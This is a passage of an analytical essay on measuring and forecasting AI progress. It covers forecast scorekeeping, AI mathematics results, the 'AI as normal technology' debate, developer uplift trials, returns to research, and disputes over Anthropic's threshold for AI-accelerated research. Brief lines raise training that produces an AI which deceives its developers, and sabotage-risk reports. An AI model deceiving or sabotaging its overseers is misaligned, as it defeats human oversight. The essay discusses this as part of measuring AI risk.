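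He scored them in October 2026, before most of the deadlines, which tilts the result slightly toward finding his forecasts too low. The record score on a test can only rise, so a forecast for December can be proved too low in March, but not too high until December. The revenue forecast, which seemed the most likely of his five to prove too optimistic, was still open. But the two misses are much too large to be explained by the early scoring. They are less independent than they look, because both tests measure the kind of reasoning that improved fastest.

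The choice of forecasts matters even more. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks the "loudest public predictions about AI", had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and judged only the one that AI would win Olympiad gold correct. The misses included forecasts that AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who selects the boldest statements and counts late ones as failures will find that AI was overhyped. Todd allowed leaders' forecasts to come true up to a year late and concluded that they had done fairly well.

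Accuracy also depends on who makes the forecast. Epoch AI found that in a survey from around the start of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were fairly close on two tests of programming and computer use, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Well after that survey, Todd gave a lower FrontierMath forecast for a year later, even though he was more optimistic than most of his panel. The survey's respondents may have followed AI unusually closely.

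The wording of a question can change what a number means. The panel was asked what share of its members would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030, but the first report seemed to present the answers as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. Someone who thought rapid progress nearly impossible, but expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would have answered 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after critics, including titotal, pointed out the problem.

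People who forecast technology well may not do as well on other subjects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's older scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario's technical predictions largely held up, including its prediction of chatbots that write notes to themselves and then act as agents. Most of its political and cultural predictions didn't. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph worked well for predicting AI capabilities, but elections have no comparable trend to extend.

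Keeping score helped Todd, at least, find two mistakes in his forecasts. He had placed many of them halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one after it, because he was unsure which would last. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, when on the usual curve it can be as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

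### Counting results in mathematics

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. In November 2026, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

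As the results arrived, some people suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. In May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry (Schneier, 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*). Disproving a general claim takes only one case where it fails, which a machine might find by trying a vast number of possibilities, while proving the claim takes an argument that covers every case. If AI's successes were nearly all counterexamples, they would be much weaker evidence of its ability to reason.

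Counting past results can test the claim that AI depends unusually heavily on counterexamples in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and eight times the previous record for a full year. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the count does not support the claim.

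The comparison with human mathematicians matters most, because without it readers can't tell whether "a fifth" is a lot or a little. Ranking problems by how often papers mention them also stops anyone from choosing the ones that suit their case, although famous problems may differ from the rest.

A second count, of less famous problems, gives nearly the same share. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 78 of the results, or 21%, were counterexamples. The two counts aren't fully independent, because some of these problems probably appear in djbinder's count too. OpenAI also chose which problems to try, and a list with more false conjectures would have produced more counterexamples.

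Measuring how much AI has sped up mathematics as a whole is much harder. Submissions to arXiv, the main site for new papers, have doubled in some areas in less than a year. METR (2026) thinks mathematical discovery has probably accelerated, but has found no good way to measure the value of the additional work.

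## Which disagreements cannot be settled by measurement?

Counting counterexamples in mathematics worked because everyone agrees on what a counterexample is. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the debate over whether AI will transform society lacks such common ground. In their view, people in that debate disagree mainly about how technology changes in the long run, and technical knowledge of AI won't settle that.

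### Rival histories of technology

Fisher and Severini divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but less dramatic ones. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

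People who use the same data can still disagree about where progress is heading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took much of the data for his book *The Singularity Is Near* from the research of Theodore Modis, who rejects his conclusion. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off. But he thinks a steeper curve always follows, so technology as a whole grows exponentially. Modis thinks the whole follows an S-curve too. On a standard S-curve, when something has reached 1% of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is still 99% of the original, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 90%. With noisy data and an unknown ceiling, it would be very hard to tell the early part of an S-curve from exponential growth.

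Fisher and Severini trace the debate to three questions whose answers, they say, are "not liable to scientific proof". The first is whether non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether we would recognise it. The second is how far ahead it makes sense to predict. Acemoglu stopped his economic forecast at ten years, whereas Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang and extends it past the 2040s. The third is whether technology will grow exponentially, keep a steady pace or stagnate, which depends on whether innovations outpace the new bottlenecks that appear as the world gets more complex.

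People often choose a curve before the data can justify one. The AI 2027 forecasters and titotal had the same measurements of time horizons but disagreed about which curve to draw through them. Events can still count against a view of history without disproving it, so proof is too high a standard. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the US it has passed 90%. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, and it did not.

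The question about bottlenecks also resembles the one about *r*, the returns to research, but covers all technology. Fisher and Severini cite a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and treat it as evidence against the transformationalists. But progress continues at the same speed if research effort doubles over the same period, and could speed up if AI made effort grow much faster.

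### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish four stages: invention of new methods, innovation (turning methods into products), adoption by people and firms, and diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They give no probabilities and say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition.

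Capability curves are the best-measured quantities in the debate, but they matter much less if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. In their newsletter's guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", they write that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their position. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, because regulation, habits and the structure of organisations set the pace. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

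The two sides even disagree about the present. People who think AI is spreading unusually fast often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that each side gets more certain as the evidence accumulates.

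That dispute seems easier to resolve than they suggest, because the two sides are measuring different things. The chart shows how many people have tried a product, while Narayanan and Kapoor care about how long people use AI and what for. We can measure both. We can also state their main claim in terms of the lag between AI becoming able to do a task and most firms using it for that task. Researchers can estimate this lag for today's abilities, but not yet for an AI that could reorganise a firm's work by itself.

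### What the two sides agreed on

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, wrote a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who felt that he mostly talked past them. Alexander thought the dispute depended on whether AI would start improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned self-improvement, because they thought better technical design couldn't remove obstacles outside the AI.

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November, both teams signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival within the next decade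 would mean the normal-technology view had failed or stopped being useful. They also agreed that companies hadn't solved alignment (making AI behave as people intend), that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

They expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, but disagreed about how much that would matter for real work. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that even at the end of that year AI might still fail to book a flight to Paris. The AI 2027 team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

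Since then, the two sides' expectations for the next few years have moved apart. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI to make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027 unless companies slowed down. Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through self-improvement, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They now plan to measure progress towards self-improvement, which gives the two sides a near-term question in common.

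One of their shared forecasts may already have failed. They expected that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029, yet in 2026 AI resolved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Whether this refutes the forecast depends on whether mathematics counts as science, and on whether a model counts as independent when people choose its problems.

### Turning a philosophical claim into a quantity

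Some alignment researchers argue that people often talk past each other because they have different numbers in mind without saying so. They propose looking for *quantitative cruxes*, which are quantities that would help answer a vague question, such as how easily training could produce an AI that deceives its developers. An experiment must be able to determine each quantity in principle, even if nobody could run that experiment in practice.

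The method works well for one version of the dispute about exponential progress. This version defines an AI's level as the longest time limit at which the AI still beats most experts on most mental tasks. In 2023 one researcher expected this limit to grow tenfold every 18 months, while Kokotajlo expected each tenfold increase to take less time than the last. METR's time horizons measure something similar, and their doubling times imply that a tenfold increase takes about 22 months at the rate since 2019, but only 10 months at the rate since 2024. So far the evidence supports Kokotajlo's prediction, at least on software tasks.

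The method works less well for goals. To judge how easily a dangerous AI could arise, the researchers ask how small a network could be and still act as a "general consequentialist", roughly a system that can plan its way to a wide range of goals. They define this by a list of tasks that the network must be able to do with limited computation. It must pass an hour-long Turing test, play chess at a rating of 2400, predict next week's stock prices better than any existing organisation, produce publishable research, and get a satellite into orbit starting with only $100 and internet access.

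With such a list, the question has a definite answer, even if nobody can find it yet. But removing the satellite could change the answer a lot. By this definition, even a huge table listing the right action for every situation would have goals. Many people would deny that, and a more precise estimate of the network's size wouldn't change their minds, because their objection is to the definition. The definition may still be good enough for someone who only wants to know what a system could do.

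Tests can answer Fisher and Severini's question about non-biological intelligence if intelligence means doing certain tasks. But the philosopher John Searle and others have argued that real intelligence may require something only biology provides, so no test score would persuade them.

### Four kinds of disagreement

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What numbers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable now | Can AI do open-ended research? | Answer it, within an error range |
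| Measurable only after the event | Would self-improving AI overcome the obstacles to adoption? | Provide probabilities and early signs |
| Dependent on a choice of definition | Is this system "AGI"? | Replace the word with a rate or a score |
| Dependent on values | How much risk is acceptable? | Show where the decision changes |

Whether AI can do open-ended research was a matter of opinion until people designed tests for it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within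 the first ten hours and left more than half of their budgets unspent. A rerun of one question with a different model failed in much the same ways.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Owen and Bye (2026) avoided relying on graders' opinions in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains. Neither result shows what next year's models will do, but researchers can repeat both tests.

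We can't learn whether self-improving AI would overcome the obstacles to adoption unless someone builds it. Even then, people's choices would affect the result. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. If governments followed their advice and AI spread slowly, that wouldn't show that slow adoption was inevitable.

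Some predictions about events depend on how a word is defined. According to a comment on *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Whether that has happened depends on how often an assistant may fail and still "work". One that books the right flight 99 times out of 100 may be good enough for a traveller who checks the ticket, but a company that books 10,000 flights a day would get 100 wrong bookings daily. People who agree on the 99% no longer need to argue about whether the assistant "works". But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we would necessarily know whether someone had built AGI, even afterwards, because the concept is so imprecise.

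Consciousness, which Barak set aside as too speculative, is harder to classify. A definition can't settle whether an AI suffers, because the answer doesn't depend on what we call it. But there is no agreed test, so any measurement depends on first choosing a theory of consciousness. For now, it most resembles the disputes about definitions. Second Thoughts warns that the moral status of AI may never be resolvable as a question of fact, even in hindsight.

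Numbers can still show how much is at stake. Suppose 100 million AI agents are running, and someone gives a 1% chance that today's agents are conscious. The expected number of conscious agents is a million, but this average is misleading because the agents are so alike that probably either none or nearly all of them are conscious. How much we should sacrifice to guard against a 1% chance of mistreating 100 million minds is a question of values.

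Measurement cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average. Someone who counts only people alive today would support the delay unless it caused more than 8 million deaths, for example by holding up new medicines. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much higher death toll. A third person might think companies have no right to risk strangers' lives, and support the delay without adding up lives at all.

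No measurement can show which of these people is right, but we can use numbers to work out when their differences matter. If the delay lowered the risk by 5 percentage points, it would save 400 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would save more lives than it lost even if AI could have prevented every death during it. All three people would then support the delay, and they could disagree only about whether it would lower the risk that much, which is a question of fact.

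## What would a more quantitative debate require?

Many factual questions about AI remain open because nobody has collected the evidence, or because the companies that have it keep it secret. Some of this evidence would cost almost nothing to get, but some would require companies to act against their own interests.

### Cheap forecasts

AI systems have made good forecasts much cheaper. On questions that Metaculus asked between May and August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

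AI forecasters could make it easier to find cruxes. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk took 22 people eight weeks, and one of its best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between opponents. AI forecasters could go through thousands of candidate questions and estimate how likely some larger outcome would be given each possible answer. People could then concentrate on the few questions whose answers would change those estimates a lot.

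But the bots' track record comes from questions that were resolved within months, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of their forecasts for 2050. Systems trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, too.

A forecast is also only as informative as its question. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, considers Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI that automates or accelerates AI research, and gives a roughly 30% chance that a threshold crossing will be reported by late 2027. Google says its Gemini 4 Argon model has reached neither threshold. Whether a company reports a crossing depends on how it interprets its own rules as well as on what its AI can do.

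### Benchmarks that answer a question

Most benchmarks measure whether AI can do one kind of task, which may not be what anyone in the debate needs to know. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) instead starts with the questions, including whether AI can do whole jobs, whether it is improving where the economic effects would be large, and whether trailing developers lag equally in every field. It also asks why benchmark scores rise together, whether AI can do AI research, and whether it learns from repeated attempts. The remaining questions are how much extra thinking time helps, how far training carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and whether AI can have new ideas.

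How much we can infer from the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on why scores in different fields rise together. Companies may be buying training data for each field separately, in which case a rising index is little evidence of progress in a field they have neglected. But if the scores reflect a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, a rising index would be good evidence of progress even in fields that nobody tests.

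For the question about learning, Epoch has AI models play a long, strategic board game repeatedly. So far the models have improved little or not at all with practice. If that changed, there would be less reason to rely on safety tests done before release, because a model might become more capable afterwards.

AI research is harder to turn into a benchmark. The most important work happens inside companies, where outsiders can't observe it, and giving every model a realistic supply of chips would be expensive or impossible.

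### What happens when people won't work without AI

Another approach is to measure how AI affects people doing their normal jobs. For a trial in early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

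METR began a larger trial in August 2025. The table gives the results of both trials.

| Participants | Number | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) considers the apparent progress in the later figures an unreliable signal. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

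Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. AI cuts nine to 18 hours each and the tenth to two hours, which saves 18% of the total time. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the measured saving is only 10%.

Recording the time spent on tasks also became harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials where each person uses AI for every task or for none. The second design would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more people might refuse to join. Paying people to work without AI will also cost more as AI improves.

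Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give anything up. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that it made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

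There are good reasons to suspect the answers are too high. Respondents recalled that in March 2025 AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR was finding a slowdown in its first trial at that time, though with different people and a different measure. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked at the public work of two people who had reported at least tenfold gains, and was confident that both had overstated them.

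The trial's estimate that AI makes people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast is probably too low, while the survey's estimate of 3 times is probably too high. The survey is also slightly more recent. METR recommends that AI companies run better surveys of their own, ask about value instead of speed, and question managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

### Experiments on research itself

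Even a perfect measurement of developers' speed wouldn't tell us *r*, the returns to research. Estimates of *r* come from historical records in which staff, chips and algorithms all grew together. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about whether labour can replace compute from the same records. In 2025, researchers proposed changing one thing at a time instead:

| Experiment | What it would identify |
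|---|---|
| Give researchers compute budgets of different sizes, chosen at random | How far a shortage of compute holds back discovery |
| Find new algorithms in small training runs, then test them in larger ones | Whether cheap experiments can replace expensive ones |
| Vary the training data and the algorithms separately | How much of "algorithmic" progress really comes from better data |

If better data turned out to explain most of the progress, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would look less likely.

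The experiment with random budgets would need to be large. In Greenblatt's formula, research effort is proportional to compute^0.45, so researchers with twice the compute should achieve about 1.37 times as much. If the exponent is instead two thirds, roughly compute's share of development costs, they should achieve 1.59 times as much. Under Cobb–Douglas, *r* would have to be above 1.8 for progress to accelerate with the first exponent, and above 3 with the second. But researchers also vary widely in how much they achieve. If a researcher one standard deviation above average achieves 2.7 times as much as a typical colleague, distinguishing the two exponents would take about 700 people.

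A bigger difference in compute budgets would help a lot. If half the researchers got 16 times as much as the others, the predicted ratios would be 3.5 and 6.3, and about 45 people would be enough. The researchers could also be AI agents, since the dispute is about what AI researchers could achieve with limited chips, and the same model can attempt a problem hundreds of times. The results would apply only to agents of that ability, though.

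None of this would show how quickly ideas get harder to find, because measuring that takes years of results. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale also requires enough chips for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it. One critic thought it would be more useful to study what prevents AI from automating research tasks today, such as its difficulty learning on the job. The debate needs both, because such studies would help us predict when AI could do the research, while *r* concerns what would happen next.

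### Data that only companies have

AI companies could answer some of these questions without new experiments. According to the notes for Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), they hold the decisive data. In the podcast, Forethought's Tom Davidson and James Tillman discuss the case for publishing it.

Davidson wants companies to publish data that would show how much larger training runs inflate their estimates of algorithmic progress. In his invented example, the gain over a year was 3.3-fold at the new scale but only 2.5-fold at the old one. Suppose the company also disclosed that its research effort had tripled over the year. Outsiders could then calculate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, using logarithms:

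*r* = ln(3.3) / ln(3) ≈ 1.1 at this year's scale

*r* = ln(2.5) / ln(3) ≈ 0.8 at last year's scale

One estimate is above the threshold of 1 and the other is below it, though Davidson expects the real difference to be smaller. To measure effort, outsiders would also need to know how many people do research, how much of their work AI does, and how much compute goes to experiments.

Companies have reasons to withhold details. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

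Even people who don't care about Anthropic's profits should give some weight to the worry about speeding up rivals. Anyone who fears an intelligence explosion has reason not to want every developer to learn the fastest way to start one. But this is a much better reason to hide methods than to hide growth rates. An engineer can't work out how to make algorithms 2.5 times as efficient just from knowing that a rival did it. Publishing growth rates still carries some risk, because it might encourage other companies to spend more on automating research.

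Outsiders can also inspect secret data without publishing it, as METR did, but readers then have to trust the inspectors. METR itself thought its readers had to trust it "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give lawmakers access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, whereas a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever the results become inconvenient.

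### A threshold with consequences

A number gets harder to measure honestly when a decision depends on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, and one of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. But the company said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2023).

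Two weeks later, a rewritten policy defined the threshold numerically. AI would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling overall progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress.

The two readings differ greatly. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally to research, and better algorithms account for half of all progress. Doubling researchers' productivity then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.41, but overall progress by a factor of only 1.2. AI would have crossed the threshold much earlier on the productivity reading.

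The version in force since July also changed the basis of comparison. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. This usefully prevents a recovery from a slow year from counting as acceleration, but it can also raise the threshold. If progress averaged one unit a year between 2018 and 2024 but reached 1.5 units a year in its fastest sustained period, the threshold would rise from two units a year to three.

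In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

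Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, but it didn't disclose how close that estimate was to two. If the standard error were 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded two would be 46%. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already concluded that the company's previous report, from February, didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

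The outside check also came late. On November 5, almost four months after July 15, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of that date might have crossed the threshold. If the pace of progress really had doubled, the company had by then made progress that would have taken more than seven months at its old pace. In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had.

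All this happened even though crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to fairly little. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company must pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap, which it describes as "ambitious but achievable". If Anthropic had to stop training instead, it would have a much stronger reason to prefer a figure of 1.97 to one of 2.

Companies could reduce this problem by publishing the whole estimate with its range and by agreeing beforehand to act once the chance of a crossing reaches, say, 25%. They could also let someone else judge the evidence. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its shareholders, has had the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

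Anthropic has also tried making one precaution independent of whether a model has crossed the threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. That removes one incentive for the company to decide that a model falls just short.
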